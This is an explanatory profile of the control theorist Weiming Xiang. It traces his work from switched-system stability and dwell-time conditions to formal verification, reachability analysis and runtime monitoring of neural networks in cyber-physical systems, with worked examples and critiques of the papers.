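# Weiming Xiang: from control theory to neural network verification at Augusta University

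## Training in control theory and switched systems, to 2015

Weiming Xiang is a control theorist and computer scientist at Augusta University in Georgia, US. He works on mathematical proofs that cyber-physical systems, meaning physical systems such as cars or drones that computers sense and control, will stay safe. Since the mid-2010s, much of his work has concerned systems that contain neural networks. Augusta University's staff page *Weiming Xiang* lists him as an associate professor in the School of Computer and Cyber Sciences, with interests that include control theory, hybrid systems and "Safe AI". He started with control theory and hybrid systems, and his earliest publications, from 2008, are about systems that change abruptly from one way of behaving to another and how to prove that they settle down.

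### Education and early posts

Xiang earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from East China Jiaotong University in Nanchang in 2005 and a master's degree in automation from Nanjing University of Science and Technology in 2007. His master's thesis won awards that year from the university and Jiangsu Province. From 2007 he taught system and control theory as a lecturer at Southwest University of Science and Technology in Mianyang. He still held that job while studying for his doctorate, according to the author's note in Xiang and Xiao's 2014 article in the control journal *Automatica*, *Stabilization of switched continuous-time systems with all modes unstable*.

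Xiang then earned his doctorate from Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu in 2014. He studied in the department of transportation and logistics, and his thesis applied formal methods (techniques for proving that a system meets a written requirement) to hybrid traffic systems. The university named it an outstanding dissertation of the year.

His main co-author in this period was Jian Xiao, a professor of electrical engineering at Southwest Jiaotong since 1994. Xiang's *Publications* page lists more than thirty journal articles that he and Xiao published between 2011 and 2015, some with other co-authors.

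### Control and stability at a road junction

A controller is a device or program that measures a system and adjusts it towards some goal. At a road junction, a traffic light controller can measure the queue on each approach and adjust how long each group of traffic movements has a green light. This is feedback control, in which longer queues get longer green times, whereas a fixed timetable stays the same whatever the queues.

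A junction is also a hybrid system, meaning it both changes continuously and makes discrete jumps. In *On-line Traffic Signalization using Robust Feedback Control*, differential equations model the flow of traffic and finite-state machines model the rest. On his *Projects* page, Xiang calls the continuous behaviour "flow" and the discrete behaviour "jump". A switched system is a kind of hybrid system that has several modes, each with its own equations of motion, and a switching signal that determines which mode is active. The dwell time is how long the system stays in one mode before switching.

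Xiang and Xiao (2014), in *Real-time signalization for an oversaturated intersection via switched system approach*, studied a junction where one green period is too short to clear the waiting cars, so some must wait for the next. They modelled it as a switched system that advances in discrete time steps, and set the green times with a group of linear feedback rules, in which the green time depends on the queues in fixed proportions. They also estimated an upper limit on queue length and made it as small as they could, because an overflowing queue can cause further congestion.

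A companion article in Chinese by Xiang, Xiao and Y. Jiang, *Hybrid control for over-saturated signalized intersection based on switched system* (2014), translates both aims into standard problems of control theory. Clearing the queue becomes a problem of exponential stability. A system is stable here if it returns to rest after a disturbance, and exponentially stable if it does so at least as fast as decay by some fixed percentage per unit of time. For example, a queue of 40 cars that shrinks by a tenth in every cycle falls to about 14 after ten cycles. Avoiding overflow becomes a problem of boundedness, which is whether the queue ever passes a given ceiling. This is close to the problem of reachable sets (all the states a system can get to), which Xiang later studied.

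To prove stability, control theorists look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of the distance from rest. For the junction, it might be a weighted sum of the squared queue lengths. If that sum falls at every step, whatever the queue lengths, the queues must shrink toward zero, so there is no need to simulate every possible traffic pattern. For linear systems, finding suitable weights reduces to solving a set of linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can do. Xiang and Xiao designed the feedback rules in *Real-time signalization* this way. The proof applies to a real junction only as far as the model's figures for arriving and departing cars are right.

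### Why timing matters

Switching complicates the search for a Lyapunov function because, according to the survey chapter *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, a hybrid system can become unstable even when each of its subsystems is exponentially stable.

Della Rossa (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Switched Systems with Lower and Upper Bounds*, gives an example with two modes. Each mode alone makes the state spiral inwards along an ellipse, which is tall for one mode and wide for the other. Switching after every half turn, or about 1.57 time units, brings the system to rest. The state spirals outwards if the switch comes after every three-quarter turn, because each period in a mode then begins at the narrow end of an ellipse and finishes at the long end. With light damping, Della Rossa could prove that the half-turn schedule tolerates delays of up to about 0.1 time units.

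The classical way to keep a switched system stable is to switch slowly. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains that each switch injects some energy, which has time to dissipate if all the modes are stable and the system stays in each one long enough. So a minimum dwell time is enough for stability.

Xiang's first papers refine this idea. In *Stability analysis of switched systems under dynamical dwell time control approach* (2009), Zhengrong Xiang and Weiming Xiang proposed a "dynamical" dwell time that restricts the choice of switching times less than the ordinary kind. They first treated systems with only stable modes, then systems with both stable and unstable modes. Zhengrong Xiang is at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, where Weiming Xiang had taken his master's degree. Other early papers deal with asynchronous switching, where the system has changed mode but the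 controller is still applying the rule for the old one.

For systems that mix stable and unstable modes, the usual method was to spend long enough in the stable modes to offset the growth from the unstable ones. This method doesn't work when every mode is unstable.

### Stabilising a system with no stable mode

Xiang and Xiao took up this problem in *Automatica*. Researchers already knew that careful switching could stabilise such a system, but most of their methods were state-dependent, meaning that the controller chose the next mode based on the system's state. Xiang and Xiao wanted a rule that depended only on time. In *Stability analysis of switching systems with all modes unstable*, Yu and Feng (2024) give two advantages of time-based rules: the designer does not have to divide the space of possible states into regions, and there is no danger of infinitely many switches in a finite time.

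At the junction, the east–west queue grows while the north–south lights are green, and it would grow without limit if the lights never changed. The same happens to the north–south queue in the other phase. Yet alternating between the two phases can keep both queues short. Xiang and Xiao likewise treated switching as a stabilising force, whereas most earlier work had treated it as a source of trouble.

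Give each mode *i* its own Lyapunov function *Vᵢ*. Wang, Karimi and Wu, in *Conditions for the stability of switched systems containing unstable subsystems*, who later relaxed the approach, state the conditions compactly in a corollary:

- While mode *i* is active, *Vᵢ* may grow, but at a rate of at most η: d*Vᵢ*/d*t* ≤ η*Vᵢ*, with η > 0.
- At every switch from a mode *j* to a mode *i*, the new function starts at no more than a fraction ρ of the old one's final value: *Vᵢ* ≤ ρ*Vⱼ*, with 0 < ρ < 1.
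- The longest permitted stay, τmax, satisfies ρ · exp(η · τmax) < 1.

Each *Vᵢ* must also lie between two increasing functions of the distance from rest, so that the distance tends to zero whenever *V* does. During one stay, *V* grows by a factor of at most exp(η · τmax), and the next switch multiplies it by at most ρ. The product of these factors is below one, so *V* shrinks by at least a fixed proportion from each switch to the next and tends to zero.

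If the growth rate is 0.3 and each switch halves *V*, every stay in a mode must be shorter than ln 2 / 0.3, or about 2.3 time units, to guarantee stability. With stays of 2 units, *V* grows by a factor of 1.82 in each mode and falls to 0.91 of its earlier value after the switch, so ten rounds reduce it to 39 per cent of its initial value. With stays of 2.5 units, *V* ends each round at 1.06 times its earlier value, and stability is no longer guaranteed. The system might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a better choice of functions might prove it.

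Xiang and Xiao's computable version, for linear systems, adds a lower limit on the dwell time to the upper one. Without a lower limit, a schedule could keep leaving an unstable mode for only an instant before returning to it, and the other mode would never run long enough to help stabilize the system.

The construction of the functions also uses the lower limit. With two modes and fixed weights, halving at every switch would require *V₂* ≤ ½*V₁* when switching from the first mode to the second and *V₁* ≤ ½*V₂* when switching back. Together these give *V₁* ≤ ¼*V₁*, which no positive number satisfies, so the weights must change during the stay. Xiang and Xiao varied the weights using the discretised Lyapunov function, a technique they borrowed from the study of systems with time delays. As Wang and colleagues describe it, one divides the minimum stay into equal segments, chooses a set of weights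 at each division point, and changes the weights linearly between points. After the minimum stay, the weights remain constant. The computer then has only finitely many inequalities to solve, and the switching condition compares the old mode's final weights with the new mode's initial ones. Xiang and Xiao added an algorithm that searches for the admissible lower and upper limits.

Their numerical example has two modes in two dimensions, with the matrices

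A₁ = [−1.9, 0.6; 0.6, −0.1] and A₂ = [0.1, −0.9; 0.1, −1.4],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Each has one direction in which the state grows slowly (eigenvalues of about 0.08 and 0.04) and one in which it shrinks fast (about −2.08 and −1.34). The growing directions differ: mode 1 diverges nearly along the second axis and mode 2 nearly along the first. Spending one time unit in each by turns, the system shrinks in the long run to about a fifth of its size per full cycle, although it would drift away to infinity in either mode alone.

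Ten years later, Della Rossa ran a different test on the same two matrices and proved stability for all stays between 0.6 and about 2.32 time units, a range that Xiang and Xiao's technique had missed. (The similarity to the 2.3 in the worked case is a coincidence.) His test also recovered values consistent with theirs, so the 2014 result is valid but conservative.

Wang and colleagues objected to a different feature, the requirement that every switch shrink *V*. They allowed some switches to increase it, provided that these are rare enough. In the worked case, with stays of one time unit, a stay followed by a switch that halves *V* multiplies it by 0.67, and a stay followed by a switch that raises *V* by a fifth multiplies it by 1.62. Five halving switches for every four raising ones are then just enough to make *V* shrink overall. Their own example is an object that moves freely unless pushed,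 with a main controller and two backups that have all partly or wholly failed. None of the three controllers can bring the object to rest at its target point alone, but switching among them every 0.12 seconds does.

The publisher's page for the *Automatica* article lists 397 works that cite it. Yu and Feng also reuse its example in their simulation of an experimental aircraft with three operating points, where the first two of the three matrices are exactly A₁ and A₂. The simulation is therefore useful for comparing methods but is weak evidence about aircraft.

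### From sufficient to exact conditions

Xiang's next papers on dwell time move towards stability conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Such conditions determine whether a system is stable, while a condition that is only sufficient can prove stability but is inconclusive when the system fails it.

One obstacle was uncertainty about the system itself. An exact description of how the system evolves during time τ in a mode with matrix *A* uses the matrix exponential, exp(*A*τ). If *A* is known only to lie within some range, conditions containing the exponential are hard to check because they are not convex in *A*, so checking the extremes of the range does not cover the values in between. Xiang and Xiao's *Convex sufficient conditions on asymptotic stability and l2 gain performance* (2014) avoided this problem in discrete time with a Lyapunov function that depends on the dwell time.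 The paper's conditions are all convex in the system matrices, so they extend to uncertain systems.

Della Rossa cites Xiang's *On equivalence of two stability criteria for continuous-time switched systems* (2015) among his sources for the proof that the inequality with the exponential holds if and only if, for some number of segments, a chain of inequalities without it has a solution. Dividing the stay into enough segments therefore makes the second test as strong as the first. This takes more computation, and for any number of segments fixed in advance the test can still miss stable systems. *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Stability of Switched Uncertain Linear Systems* (Xiang, 2016) gave an exact condition for systems with uncertain matrices under a dwell-time constraint. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems* (Xiang, 2021)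 covered stays with both a lower and an upper limit, as in the *Automatica* article.

### Controller failures and Hong Kong

Xiang and Guisheng Zhai worked on systems whose controllers fail from time to time. Such a system is a switched system with one mode for when the controller works and another for when it fails, so dwell-time methods apply. Xiang and Zhai published a discrete-time paper on this problem with Xiao in 2015 and another with Corentin Briat in 2016.

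Xiang held a research post in mechanical engineering at the University of Hong Kong from May to October 2015. He later co-wrote two *Automatica* papers with James Lam, a control theorist at that university. One, with J. Shen, covers switched systems under a dwell-time limit whose state can never fall below zero, like the number of cars in a queue. The other, with P. Li, covers systems that switch at random.

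## Verifying neural networks with Taylor Johnson's group, 2015 to 2019

In November 2015 Xiang left Hong Kong for the University of Texas at Arlington to work as a postdoctoral researcher with Taylor Johnson. Johnson, then an assistant professor of computer science, develops methods and software for proving that cyber-physical systems meet their requirements. Both men's posts at Arlington ended in August 2016, and Xiang moved with Johnson to Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he worked in the department of electrical engineering and computer science from September 2016 to July 2019. Hoang-Dung Tran, a doctoral student in the group, co-wrote most of Xiang's papers on neural networks from these years.

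### From stability to safety

A stable system eventually comes to rest, but it may pass through a dangerous state first. For example, a drone could hit the ground before settling at the right height. Ruling this out requires knowing the reachable set, which contains every state or output the system can produce from given starting states or inputs.

Xiang's first papers with Tran and Johnson computed reachable sets for switched systems, which he already knew. His *Publications* page lists a 2016 paper on systems with a dwell-time restriction and two from 2017, one on arbitrary switching and the other on using reachable sets for safety verification. Lyapunov functions remained useful for bounding these sets. If a Lyapunov function can never exceed a certain level, the state stays in the region where the function is at or below that level, so this region contains the reachable set.

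A region of this kind is an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is easier to compute. A safety proof also needs a safety specification, which formally defines the allowed states or outputs. All others form the unsafe region. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the reachable set, so the system is safe.

Like the sufficient conditions for stability, this test can be inconclusive. Suppose a system's true outputs lie between 2 and 3, and anything above 5 is unsafe. An over-approximation from 1 to 4 proves that the system is safe, but one from 1 to 6 is inconclusive because it doesn't show whether any true output is above 5.

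### Maximum sensitivity

From 2017 the group applied this reasoning to neural networks. In a feedforward network, signals pass once through layers of neurons, from input to output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Testing cannot cover the infinitely many possible inputs, and a slight change to an input can make even a well-trained network give a wrong output.

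In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017), Xiang, Tran and Johnson explained why they could not simply reuse Lyapunov functions, which other researchers had used to bound the reachable sets of recurrent networks. The state of those recurrent networks evolves over time according to differential equations. A feedforward network is a set of algebraic equations with no state that moves towards rest, so a Lyapunov function would have no decrease to track.

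They instead used simulations and bounded how much the output could change between the simulated inputs. The method first divides the set of inputs into square cells (cubes, if there are three inputs). Each cell has a radius δ, the most that an input in the cell can differ from the centre in any coordinate. One run of the network gives the output at the centre. The maximum sensitivity is the most that any output coordinate can differ from its value at the centre while the input stays in the cell. Earlier definitions of sensitivity took an average, which helps in designing networks but is useless for a safety proof, where a single bad input matters.

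The bound passes through the network layer by layer:

- For each neuron, find the largest and smallest weighted sum that any input in the cell can produce. These are the sum at the centre plus and minus δ times the total of the weights' absolute values.
- Apply the activation function to both. The method assumes that this function never decreases, so no input in the cell can give an output outside these two values. The larger of their distances from the output at the centre is the neuron's error.
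- Take the largest error in the layer as the radius for the next layer, and repeat.

The paper's first example has two inputs between 0 and 1, five hidden neurons and two outputs, with random weights. The hidden neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With a radius of 0.1, 25 cells cover the inputs. Take the middle cell, centred on (0.5, 0.5), and the first hidden neuron, which has weights −0.9507 and −0.7680 and bias 1.1836. At the centre, its weighted sum is

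−0.9507 × 0.5 − 0.7680 × 0.5 + 1.1836 = 0.324.

Within the cell, the sum can change by at most 0.1 × (0.9507 + 0.7680) = 0.172, so it lies between 0.152 and 0.496. The tanh values at the lower end, centre and upper end are 0.151, 0.313 and 0.459. The neuron's output can therefore fall by 0.162 or rise by 0.146, and its error is the larger of the two, 0.162.

The same calculation gives smaller errors for the other four neurons, so 0.162 becomes the radius for the output layer. That layer has no tanh, so the final bound is 0.162 times the larger of its two sums of absolute weights. The sums are 4.34 for the first output and 4.46 for the second, which gives a bound of about 0.72. The network's output at the centre is about (−3.14, 0.64), and every input in the cell gives an output within that bound of it in each coordinate.

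The union of the 25 output squares is an over-approximation of everything the network can produce. Smaller cells make it tighter but require more simulations:

| Radius of each cell | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s |

As a check, Xiang and colleagues generated 10,000 random outputs, all of which fell inside the union computed with the coarsest cells.

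The verification algorithm returns "unsafe" if a simulation breaks the specification, "safe" if the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe region, and "uncertain" otherwise. In a second example, the same network had to keep its first output between −3.7 and −1.5 over a long, narrow strip of inputs. With a radius of 0.1, the algorithm ran 15 simulations and returned "uncertain". Halving the radius raised the number of simulations to 60 and tightened the bound enough to change the verdict to "safe".

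They also tested a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand from the angles of its two joints. Its training data covered angles from 75 to 105 degrees, where the arm normally works, but the safety check covered 60 to 120 degrees, including a buffer zone with no training data. With cells of radius 0.05 radians, the check was inconclusive. A further 5,000 random trials found no unsafe output but could not rule one out. With cells of radius 0.02, the check proved the network safe. The proof is about the predicted positions, so it extends to the real arm only if the predictions are accurate, and there is least reason to expect that in the buffer zone.

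The maximum-sensitivity method's main advantage over its rivals was that it worked with any activation function that never decreases, which includes most common ones. Reluplex, a solver published the same year, handled only networks with the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Earlier work on S-shaped functions had replaced them with piecewise approximations and, by the group's account, could handle at most 20 hidden neurons.

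The method scales poorly with the number of inputs. Covering a cube of side 1 in *n* dimensions, one for each input, with cells of radius δ takes 1/(2δ) cells along each side, rounded up, and that number to the power *n* in total. At radius 0.0125 there are 40 cells per side, so two inputs need 1,600 cells and five need about 102 million. At the speed of the example above, five inputs would take more than four hours, even for such a tiny network, and each further input would multiply the time by 40.

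### Exact sets and selective splitting

Some growth of this kind is hard to avoid, because verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In its next papers, the group looked for structure that would make typical cases faster to verify.

In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017), Xiang, Tran and Johnson computed the reachable set exactly, without using cells. They started from a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. A layer's weights and biases map it to another polyhedron, and the ReLU functions then change each part of that polyhedron according to the signs of its coordinates. If all the coordinates are positive, the part stays the same. If none is positive, it collapses to the origin. If the signs are mixed, the negative coordinates become zero and the part flattens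 onto a lower-dimensional face. The paper's printed formula for the mixed case omits this flattening, although the preceding derivation includes it. Each resulting part is also a polyhedron, so the same procedure can be applied to the next layer. Because the result is exact, the method never returns an "uncertain" verdict.

The computation this method requires depends mainly on the number of neurons. A layer of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, so it can split each polyhedron into up to 2ⁿ pieces. The paper's example has seven hidden layers of seven neurons, which allows up to 2⁴⁹ pieces, or about 560 trillion. Most of the patterns never occur, and the output set had 1,250 pieces. Computing them took 1,238 seconds on a laptop, or 705 seconds in parallel on four cores. That is a long time for a network with 49 hidden neurons, and the authors named the number of polyhedra as the main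 obstacle to verifying deeper networks.

In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), Xiang, Tran and Johnson again divided the input set into cells and allowed general activation functions, but they divided the set only where necessary to check safety. The algorithm starts with the whole input set as a single box and computes a box that contains its outputs. If the output box does not overlap the unsafe region, the input box is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the input box and repeats the check on each half, until every piece is shown to be safe or a piece becomes smaller than a preset limit. The cells end up small where the outputs come close to the unsafe region and large elsewhere.

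The new method also bounded each cell's output more tightly because it kept a separate interval for each neuron, whereas the 2017 method applied the largest error in a layer to all its neurons. For the middle cell of the worked example, this shrinks the output box from a square of side 1.45 to about 0.81 by 0.92. Xiang and colleagues proved that the excess width, the difference between the computed interval and the true range, is at most a constant times the width of the cell. Halving a cell's width halves this limit. The constant is the product of one factor per layer, each based on the size of that layer's weights, so deep networks with large weights can need very small cells.

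On a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons, the new algorithm proved safety with 4,095 intervals in 21.45 seconds. The earlier method, which used a uniform grid, needed 111,556 intervals and 294.37 seconds. For the robot arm, the new algorithm reduced the number of intervals from 729 to 15.

A third test used a network that recognises handwritten digits in 400-pixel images with 97.5 per cent accuracy. For all 5,000 images, the algorithm proved that changing the brightness of the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 patch in the top left corner by up to 0.5 could not alter the network's answer. With a 4-by-4 patch, there was a change that made the network read a 2 as a 1. The proof is narrow because it covers only nine pixels in a corner where a digit rarely has any ink. Extending it to the whole image would be much harder, because halving each pixel's range once gives 512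 boxes for nine pixels but a 121-digit number of boxes for 400.

### Networks inside control loops

These results all concern a network on its own. In a neural network control system, the network takes a physical system's state as input and outputs a control action, which changes the next state the network receives. Xiang, Tran, Joel Rosenfeld and Johnson started with a case close to Xiang's earlier field. Their 2018 conference paper combined the exact ReLU method with piecewise linear systems.

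*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) extended the approach to other activation functions, since engineers had often built controllers for complex systems with tanh and similar functions. The algorithm alternates between the network and the plant, the physical system being controlled. It computes the set of possible measurements from the set of possible states, then bounds the control actions that the network could output, using cells as before. An existing tool for differential or difference equations then computes where those actions could take the plant, and the resulting set of states is the starting point for the next time step.

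The demonstration used a small system with a linear plant of two state variables and a controller with five hidden neurons, both with random coefficients. The algorithm showed that the state would avoid a given square for ten time steps, and 1,000 random trajectories stayed within the computed sets.

Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so any looseness carries forward. The calculation in this example added more looseness by combining every possible state with every possible control action. A real controller chooses its action in response to the state, so many of those combinations could never occur. The guarantee also covers only the chosen period, whereas the Lyapunov proofs in Xiang's earlier work apply to all future time.

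In 2020, after moving to Augusta, Xiang published *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* with Tran, Xiaodong Yang (another of Johnson's doctoral students) and other colleagues. The paper used a more realistic test, adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance from the one in front. The controller had two layers of 20 tanh neurons and five inputs, including the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead, and it updated the acceleration every 0.2 seconds.

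Inside a loop, the algorithm needs a tight bound on the network's output at every step, before it is clear whether the physical system will be safe. The network's output has no unsafe region of its own to guide the splitting, so the algorithm runs the network on many sample inputs and finds the smallest box containing all the sample outputs. A cell needs further splitting only if its computed outputs extend beyond that box, because splitting any other cell would not make the overall range smaller. On the robot arm, this gave the same output range as a uniform grid, but with 397 intervals instead of 16,384 and in about 3 per cent of the time.

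In the driving scenario, the car in front brakes suddenly. The two cars start 83 to 86 units apart at almost the same speed. The required gap depends on the speed of the car behind and is about 52 units at first. Xiang and colleagues proved that the actual gap stays larger than required for the next five seconds. The proof covers every starting position and speed in the stated ranges, but only one pattern of braking.

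### Star sets and NNV

Tran led the group's next step, a new way to represent the sets. A star set describes a polyhedron by a centre, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far one may go in each direction. A computer passes it through a layer's weights by transforming only the centre and the directions, while the limits stay the same. This takes much less computation than recomputing the faces of a polyhedron, as the 2017 ReLU method had to do.

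According to Xiang's *Publications* page, *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* appeared in 2019 with Tran as first author and Xiang sixth of seven. The other authors included Yang and two more of Johnson's doctoral students, Diego Manzanas Lopez and Patrick Musau. That year Xiang was also first author of a book chapter with Manzanas Lopez, Musau and Johnson on networks that model a physical system instead of controlling it.

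Two more papers followed at the 2020 conference on Computer-Aided Verification, when Xiang was already at Augusta. One, by Tran, Stanley Bak, Xiang and Johnson, introduced ImageStars for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The other presented NNV, the group's software tool for verifying neural networks and learning-enabled systems, which are cyber-physical systems with at least one machine-learned component. Tran was again the first author, and Xiang was sixth of eight. Xiang was a co-author of the work on star sets and NNV, and first author of the papers on maximum sensitivity, ReLU polyhedra, specification-guided splitting and closed loops.

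## Building a research programme at Augusta, 2019 to 2022

Xiang joined Augusta University's School of Computer and Cyber Sciences as an assistant professor in 2019. The school was launching an undergraduate programme in cybersecurity engineering, and its dean, Alexander Schwarzmann, wanted more research in related areas. In Augusta University's *New faculty to join the School of Computer and Cyber Sciences*, he named the security of cyber-physical systems, applications of cryptography, and supply chain security. Xiang worked on cyber-physical systems, while Hoda Maleki, who was hired at the same time, worked on cryptography and supply chains.

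Xiang taught assembly language programming from his first year. In May 2020 Augusta University gave him $30,344 for a one-year project on security design for learning-enabled systems. The university still listed him as an assistant professor when it announced that he had won an Outstanding Faculty Award. Its staff page dates the award to 2023, so he became an associate professor that year or later.

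The verification methods from Xiang's Vanderbilt years ran before a system went into use and slowed down sharply as networks grew. At Augusta, he worked on both limitations.

### Monitoring a system while it runs

A proof made before operation has to cover every starting state in a given range, so it usually takes too long to repeat while a car is moving. In *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, Xiang (2021) gave the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where some properties of the neural networks took more than 100 hours to verify. Faster algorithms would help, but they would still predict the system's behaviour from a model alone, without using sensor measurements taken during operation.

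His alternative was runtime monitoring, which checks safety during operation using current measurements. According to *Publications*, the paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2022.

The method uses an interval observer, a tool from control theory. An ordinary observer is a simulation that runs alongside the real system. It continually compares the simulated sensor readings with the real ones and adjusts the simulated state in proportion to the difference. An interval observer runs two simulations, designed so that one always stays below the true state and the other above it. If every state between the two is safe, the system is safe at that moment.

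Xiang considered systems of the form

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *f*(*x*) + Φ(*x*, *u*), with measurements *y* = *Cx*.

Here *x* is the state, *A* describes the linear part of the motion, *f* covers other known effects, Φ is the neural network, and *u* is any outside input. The lower bound *x*⁻ follows nearly the same equation:

d*x*⁻/d*t* = *Ax*⁻ + *f*⁻ + Φ⁻ + *L*⁻(*y* − *Cx*⁻).

The terms *f*⁻ and Φ⁻ are lower bounds on *f* and Φ. The last term is the correction from live measurements, and the numbers in *L*⁻, called gains, set its strength. The upper bound has an equation of the same form.

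Xiang bounded the network's output with two auxiliary networks built from its weights. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3, its first input lies between 1 and 2, and its second lies between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is smallest when the input with the positive weight is lowest and the input with the negative weight is highest, which gives 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1. The largest sum is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4. The calculation proceeds layer by layer, as in the 2018 verification algorithm, but the monitor needs to cover only the states that are possible now and does not split them into cells.

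The gains must keep each bound on the correct side of the true state. A lower bound can cross the state only if the gap between them first shrinks to zero in some variable. At that moment, the gap's rate of change depends on the gaps in the other variables, weighted by the off-diagonal entries of *A* − *L*⁻*C*, and on the slack in *f*⁻ and Φ⁻. If no off-diagonal entry is negative, the gap cannot shrink further, so the bound cannot cross.

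The paper's small example has two state variables and a network with five hidden neurons. The sensor measures only the second variable, and

*A* = [−2, 1; 3, −5].

For the upper bound, Xiang's algorithm produced gains of 1 and 8.0044, which change the matrix to [−2, 0; 3, −13.0]. Both off-diagonal entries are still non-negative, but a first gain above 1 would have made the upper-right entry negative. The correction also raises the measured variable's own decay rate from 5 to 13, so an error in that variable fades faster.

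Bounds that stay on the correct side are still useless if they grow without limit. To rule this out, Xiang used a Lyapunov function, as in his work on switched systems. The gaps between the bounds and the true values are never negative, so a weighted sum of them can serve as this function, and the conditions for it to decrease are linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. In the small example, a weight of 4 on the first variable and 1 on the second satisfies them. The gaps then shrink exponentially to within a fixed size, but may not reach zero because the monitor has only a range for the outside input, from −10 to 10.

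Choosing the gains takes the most computation, but it is done only once, before operation. After that, each update requires only one run of each auxiliary network and a few matrix multiplications. The method is even simpler if all the network's inputs from the system are measured values. Both auxiliary networks then receive the same values, and the choice of gains does not depend on the network, so choosing them is no harder for a very large network than for a small one.

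Xiang tested the monitor on adaptive cruise control, with a controller of the same size and type as in his 2020 paper. The model tracked the position, speed and acceleration of both cars, and the monitor's only information was that the acceleration command of the car in front stayed between −3 and 2 metres per second squared. In a 100-second simulation, all six variables stayed within their bounds.

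This was an easy test, because the sensors already measured the distance between the cars, the speed of the car behind and the difference in speed. The monitor could add information only about accelerations and positions on the road. No sensor measured those positions, so shifting both cars forward by the same distance would leave every reading unchanged, and no choice of gains could remove such an error from the estimated positions. The paper's condition for shrinking bounds therefore cannot hold for this six-variable model. The bounds can still be valid, and the error does not affect the distance between the cars, which matters most for a collision.

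The guarantee also depends on an accurate model and exact measurements. Xiang gave sensor noise as one reason such systems need monitoring, but his equations have no term for it. The monitor detects danger but does not intervene. Xiang listed correcting the network during operation as future work, and he and four co-authors listed it again in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024).

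### Verifying a smaller network instead

Monitoring does not replace proofs made in advance, which were still slow for large networks. Control engineers faced a similar problem with large models of physical systems. On his *Projects* page, Xiang writes that a model with thousands of state variables can sometimes be reduced to one with tens, with an error small enough that the smaller model can be used to prove properties of the original. He wanted to do the same for neural networks.

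Existing methods for compressing neural networks usually gave no guarantee of how closely the small network would match the large one. Xiang and Zhongzhu Shao provided such a guarantee in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022). Shao was at Southwest Jiaotong University, where Xiang had earned his doctorate. Two networks are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a given set. The smallest such ε is the approximate bisimulation error.

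Suppose a large network's output must stay below 5, and verification shows that the small network's output never exceeds 4.2. If the error is at most 0.5, the large network's output cannot exceed 4.7, so it is safe. If the error can reach 0.9, the output could be as high as 5.1. The proof then fails, though the large network may still be safe, and someone has to verify it directly.

Comparing the networks on sample inputs could miss the worst case, so Xiang and Shao turned the comparison into a reachable-set problem:

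- Feed the same input to both networks and run them side by side as one merged network.
- If the small network has fewer layers, add layers that pass its values on unchanged until the depths match.
- Add a final layer that subtracts the small network's output from the large one's.
- Compute the reachable set of the merged network and find its point farthest from zero. That distance is the error.

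Existing tools, including NNV, can do the last step. If a tool returns an over-approximation, the computed error may be too large but never too small, so any safety proof that uses it remains valid.

Xiang and Shao tried this on ACAS Xu. Its designers had replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Xiang and Shao compressed 27 of them to two layers of ten neurons and checked one safety property on both versions. Grouping their results by verdict gives:

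| Verdict on the original | Verdict using the compressed network | Networks | Error | Time on originals | Time on compressed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 18 | 0.0013–0.0254 | 446 s | 7 s |
| Safe | Uncertain | 6 | 0.0369–0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4 s |
| Unsafe | Uncertain | 3 | 0.0018–0.0067 | 9 s | 2 s |

The proof succeeded for every safe network with an error up to 0.0254 and failed for every safe network with a larger error. The six failures included the four networks that took longest to verify directly, so those four would still need direct verification. Verifying all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds. Checking the compressed versions first and then the nine uncertain originals would take about 1,805 seconds, roughly a fifth less.

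Even that time saving may disappear, because the reported times appear to leave out calculating the error. That calculation needs a reachable set for the merged network, which contains the whole large network, so it could take as long as checking the large network once. The method makes more sense when many checks can use the same error bound.

A control loop is such a case, because the algorithm has to bound the controller's output at every time step. Xiang and Shao returned to adaptive cruise control in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), which they had presented at a 2022 conference. They replaced a controller that had five layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of five neurons, with an error of 1.0234. In this test, the car in front brakes suddenly. Computing the reachable set for the next three seconds, or 300 time steps, took 12.355 seconds with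 the original controller and 1.099 seconds with the smaller one.

The paper makes a mistake in carrying the result back to the original network. It widens the small network's outputs by half the error instead of the full error. If one network always outputs 1 and the other always outputs 0, the error is 1, and widening the 0 by half of that does not reach 1. In the made-up example above, adding half of 0.9 to 4.2 would give 4.65 and a false proof of safety. In the cruise control test, the set computed from the small controller did enclose the set from the original, but the method as printed does not guarantee this.

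### The CAREER award and the problem of updates

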